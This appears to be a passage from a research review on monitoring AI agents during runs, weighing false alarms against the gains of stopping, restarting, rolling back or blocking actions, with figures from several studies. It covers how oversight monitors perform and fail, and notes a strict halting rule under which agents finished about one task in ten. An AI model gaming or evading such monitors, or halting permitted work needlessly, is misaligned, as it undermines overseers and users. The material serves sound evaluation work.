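Jain and Vedam also tested whether the data could show that restarting or continuing was the better choice for a particular issue, model and step. They required the confidence intervals for the two success rates not to overlap, with 95% confidence across 156 comparisons. In 53 of these, no attempt was still running at the chosen step, and none of the other 103 met the requirement.

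That outcome was inevitable with five attempts per issue and model. Even if all five restarts succeeded and all five continuations failed, the intervals would overlap, at 15% to 100% and 0% to 85%. Even with that split, the procedure would need 14 attempts on each side to separate them. The zero therefore reflects the small sample and the strict procedure, and isn't evidence that the choice between restarting and continuing doesn't matter.

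A later experiment tested a different response on four hard issues, where the agent often ended its run with three invalid tool calls in a row. Clearing the conversation at that point, while keeping the edited files, eliminated this ending, which had occurred in 18 of 20 untreated runs. The treatment would have looked completely successful to anyone counting only invalid calls, but none of the 20 treated runs solved the issue, compared with one of the untreated runs, and the average cost rose by 57%.

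### An accurate critic that lowered success

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a small language model as a critic that predicts failure during a run. On tasks outside its training set, its AUROC was 0.94. When the critic predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or let the action stand and added a warning. The researchers tried each response with both raw and calibrated probabilities, making four versions. The last column gives the best version for each model.

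| Benchmark | Agent's model | Success without critic | Success with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA, questions | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% |
| HotPotQA, questions | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% |
| HotPotQA, questions | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% |
| ALFWorld, household tasks | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 8.6% |
| ALFWorld, household tasks | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.8% |
| ALFWorld, household tasks | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 16.6% |

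Changing the threshold did not solve the problem. With Qwen on HotPotQA, success was 3 to 14 points below the baseline at all six thresholds tried. In the HotPotQA runs the researchers examined, the harm came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent would otherwise have succeeded almost at once. After one action was undone, the agent often abandoned a correct answer, started an unnecessary search and set off more alarms.

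Using the critic to time interventions added little to the success rate. Intervening at random steps, at the same rate as the critic, gave 49% success, compared with 51% for the critic at its standard threshold. Allowing interventions only after step 5 gave 53%. The critic's pooled AUROC may partly reflect task difficulty.

Vasudev and colleagues conclude that the agent's reaction to being corrected matters more than the critic's accuracy. Their test with perfect prediction supports only part of this. If the system undid actions only in runs that would otherwise fail, success would rise by 4.0 to 7.7 points, so this response would help little even with a perfect critic. But MiniMax would gain 4 points instead of losing about 26. The difference comes from interventions on runs that would have succeeded, so false alarms caused most of the loss.

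One proposal is to run a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks before turning on a critic that intervenes in runs. The pilot measures the recovery rate *r*, the share of failing runs that succeed with the critic, and the disruption rate *d*, the share of successful runs that fail with it. Intervention helps when the failure rate exceeds *d*/(*r* + *d*). In the ALFWorld pilot with Qwen, *r* was about 12% and *d* about 56%, so the break-even failure rate was 82%. The actual failure rate was 89%, and success rose by 4.7 points in the pilot. On the full set of 202 tasks, the best version gained 2.8 points.

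Within the pilot, the rule only restates that more runs recovered than broke. It becomes a prediction when someone applies *r* and *d* to new tasks, and the estimates may then be poor. The 56% is probably based on fewer than 20 runs, because so few ALFWorld runs succeeded without the critic. Still, a pilot takes little effort and can help avoid a loss as large as MiniMax's.

### When stopping saves less than a false alarm costs

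*RESCUE* uses simulated robot arms to measure directly what each response could have achieved. It saves the full state of the simulator and the robot's policy every 8 or 10 steps. From a saved state, it runs the robot forward at least four times with the policy continuing as before, and at least four times after a scripted recovery in which the arm pauses, may release its object, and pulls back. The study included 128,340 of these runs. A state counts as recoverable if a cautious estimate of the chance of success is at least 50%.

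Of the 66 runs that failed in one of the two main test conditions, only 14 contained a state the robot could recover from if the policy continued. With the scripted recovery also available, the number rose to 34. An alarm in one of those 20 additional runs could therefore be useful or useless, depending on what the robot did next. But with one deliberately weakened policy, the script reduced the number of failed runs with a recoverable state from 51 to 41 out of 87.

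A third response is to stop and reset the robot. The study calculates the resulting losses from ordinary logs, assuming that one reset is equivalent to ten successful runs of typical length. Every failed run lasts until the time limit and then needs a reset anyway, so an early alarm saves only time.

A monitor that counts steps since the robot last made progress detected 88% of failures in the same condition, on average 87 steps before the time limit, but its false alarms wasted more resets than its detections saved. Each detection saved about 0.09 resets and each false alarm wasted about 1.24, so one false alarm cancelled the savings from about 14 detections. Because successful runs also outnumbered failing ones by more than six to one, the monitor could break even only with a false-alarm rate of 1.01% or less, and its actual rate was 7.25%. Even an ideal detector that recognised every failure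 at the first step would break even at a false-alarm rate of only 2.0% to 3.3% across the two main conditions.

In those conditions, none of the real monitors was shown to cost less than never intervening, whether its alarms triggered a reset or the scripted recovery. When the researchers chose thresholds to minimise cost on validation data, five of the eight combinations of monitor and response raised no alarms on the test runs. Responding to alarms with the scripted recovery instead of a reset cut the excess cost by a factor of 3 to 13, but not enough to show a gain over never intervening.

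Only 11% to 14% of runs failed in the main conditions. One monitor led to smaller losses than never intervening in three of six tests on weakened policies, which failed more often. The exact limits depend on the penalty assumed for a reset, but the step-counting monitor still produced a net loss when that penalty was as low as the value of two successful runs.

### Restarts and rollbacks that helped

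FailFast-RestartSmart can stop runs to save computation or restart them to solve more tasks. When Wang and colleagues used it only to stop runs, with a 5% false-alarm target, it saved 14.6% to 20.4% of tokens across four models. A rule based only on the number of steps saved 10.0% to 12.0%.

Stopping runs early can't raise the success rate, and each false alarm lowers it by ending a run that would have succeeded. With the Qwen model, the monitor stopped 51 of 500 runs that would have failed and 16 that would have succeeded. This saved 20.4% of tokens but lowered the success rate from 66.6% to 63.4%. Tokens per solved task fell by about 16%, which is a good trade if there are always other tasks to work on, but not if every task matters.

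To solve more tasks, the system lets more alarms through and gives each flagged task a new attempt with a full budget. The new attempt starts without the old conversation but can inspect, apply or discard the old edits. These are the results for the Qwen model at the 25% false-alarm target:

| | Failing runs rescued, of 114 | Successful runs lost, of 80 | Success rate | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
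| No monitor | – | – | 66.6% | – |
| Fresh restart | 23 | 22 | 66.8% | 18.2% |
| Restart with old edits | 33 | 7 | 71.8% | 43.8% |

The old edits preserved 15 successes that a fresh restart would have lost, and rescued 10 more failing runs. The successes survived partly because the system lets a flagged run finish its next round of edits, which may already contain most of the solution if the alarm was false. When the researchers saved the edits at the moment of the alarm instead, they lost 15 successful runs rather than 7.

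The 5.2-point gain has a reported 95% interval of 2.8 to 7.6 points, which is probably too narrow because it treats five runs of each of 100 tasks as 500 independent runs. On two other models, restarting with old edits gained 3.0 to 4.0 points over no monitor, but its advantage over a fresh restart was too small to be statistically clear for either model alone.

Dubey obtained a larger improvement with a narrower method. The exact checks described earlier flagged the wrong answers. The system then returned the agent to the last step at which it had gathered facts and let it finish again. Dubey tried several messages on 55 wrong runs, three times each:

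| What the agent received after the rollback | Runs recovered |
|---|---|
| Nothing, only a second try | 16% |
| An instruction to use the calculator | 28% |
| A general instruction to check its work | 36% |
| The detailed finding, with values | 36% |
| The name of the failed check, without values | 45% |

A message naming the failed check raised task success over all 120 runs from 52% to 73%. It was the only message whose advantage over a plain retry remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of messages tested. Adding more detail did not help, even though 26 of the 55 detailed messages contained the correct total.

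This result was possible because the checks flagged no correct runs, so no recovery was offset by a success that the rollback broke. Dubey's statistical monitor would have been a much weaker trigger. On similar runs, it had a 54% detection rate and a 17% false-alarm rate. At those rates, a plain second try would have rescued about 5 of the 55 failing runs and put about 11 healthy ones at risk. The success rate would have fallen if more than about 40% of those 11 had then failed.

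Rollback also works only if a second try can avoid the fault. In 25 live runs with injected failures, retrying fixed four of the five runs in which the agent had drifted from its goal, and none of the others. If a tool is broken, the agent gets the same bad result again. When the agent was stuck in a loop, the benefit came from ending the run after 10 steps instead of 30.

The table shows why these responses had such different results. The first row gives shares of all failing and all healthy runs, and the other rows give shares of the flagged ones.

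| Response | Failing runs rescued | Healthy runs lost | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undo the last action (Vasudev and colleagues, ALFWorld pilot) | 12% | 56% | No critic |
| Fresh restart (Wang and colleagues) | 20% | 28% | No monitor |
| Restart with old edits (Wang and colleagues) | 29% | 9% | No monitor and fresh restart |
| Rollback naming the failed check (Dubey) | 45% | None flagged | Rollback without a message |

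The choice of control matters because some failing runs would succeed on any second try. Dubey accounts for this by comparing with a plain second try, and Wang and colleagues by comparing with a fresh restart. If the control is simply a run with no monitor, those successes are counted as gains from the system. The restart budget matters too. Jain and Vedam's restarts had to fit into the remaining calls, while those in FailFast-RestartSmart got a full new budget. Wang and colleagues did not test whether the agent could have solved more tasks by using the extra 43.8% of tokens in another way.

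### Stopping before an irreversible action

For an action that can't be undone, let *h* be the chance that it causes harm, *L* the loss if it does, and *c* the cost of stopping needlessly. Letting the action go ahead costs *hL* on average. Stopping costs (1 − *h*)*c* on average, because the stop is needless only when the action was harmless. Stopping is therefore better when *hL* > (1 − *h*)*c*, which gives

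*h* > *c* / (*c* + *L*).

If a needless stop costs $10 of staff time (*c*) and a wrong bank transfer loses $990 (*L*), the agent should stop whenever the chance of harm is above 1%. If the worst outcome is a $10 mistake in a draft, the threshold is 50%. Vasudev and colleagues' rule has the same form, with the disruption rate in place of *c* and the recovery rate in place of *L*.

The rule needs a probability, and a monitor's score of 0.01 can be treated as a 1% chance of harm only if an evaluator has checked that about one in a hundred actions with that score turns out to be harmful. The rule also assumes that stopping prevents the harm completely. *c* has to include the value of the lost work, which can be large. Under ProbGuard's strictest halting rule, the agent completed only about one task in ten.

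Each step of delay before a restart leaves less budget for the new attempt. A bank transfer, however, does no harm until the agent sends it, so the best time to decide whether to intervene is usually just before the action, when the monitor has the most evidence.

### How many false alarms each response can bear

The same reasoning gives a maximum false-alarm rate for any response:

highest false-alarm rate = (failure share / success share) × detection rate × gain per correct alarm / loss per false alarm.

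The example below compares six responses to an alarm. A solved task is worth 100 units and a complete run costs 10. One run in five fails, and the monitor detects 60% of failures halfway through. The highest acceptable false-alarm rate is therefore 0.15 times the gain divided by the loss. The restart rows use the rescue rates, loss rates and approximate token costs from FailFast-RestartSmart. The rollback row uses Dubey's 45% recovery rate and assumes that a rollback costs 1 unit and breaks 10% of healthy runs. The example also assumes that a person rescues half of the failing runs and that each review costs 20 units.

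| Response | Gain per correct alarm | Loss per false alarm | Highest false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the run | 5 | 95 | 0.8% |
| Restart from scratch | 15 | 32.5 | 7% |
| Restart with old edits | 18 | 20 | 14% |
| Ask a person | 30 | 20 | 23% |
| Block one harmful action | 500 | 10 | 30% |
| Roll back and name the failed check | 44 | 11 | 60% |

The row for blocking uses a different failure, an action that loses 500 units. The assumptions are that 1% of runs would take such an action, that the monitor catches 60% of these, and that a needless block loses 10 units because the agent has to find another way.

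Stopping a run requires a lower false-alarm rate than other responses to an alarm, because it saves at most half a run and can lose a task the agent would have solved. Consistent with this, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that early stopping gave a net benefit only once within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 to 0.93. Stopping is more worthwhile when runs are expensive relative to the value of a solved task.

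Restarting does less harm after a false alarm because the new attempt often succeeds too. Rolling back does even less because it keeps the earlier work, so a higher false-alarm rate is acceptable, but only if the cause of the failure is known and the agent accepts the correction. At the ALFWorld pilot's 56% disruption rate and 12% recovery rate, the highest acceptable false-alarm rate for a rollback would be only about 3%.

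The formula doesn't account for the limited time people have to review alarms. If 800 of 1,000 runs are healthy, a false-alarm rate of 23% would produce 184 needless reviews, and a small team might not have time for them. Asking a person to review an alarm also works only for failures that leave the reviewer time to act.

A high false-alarm rate is acceptable when the monitor blocks only one action, even though the harm is rare, because a needless block causes little loss and leaves the rest of the run intact. The loss grows if the monitor blocks several harmless actions in the same run, so the evaluator should count false blocks per action as well as per run. If a needless block usually ends the task, the loss is close to 100 units instead of 10, and the highest acceptable false-alarm rate falls from 30% to 3%.
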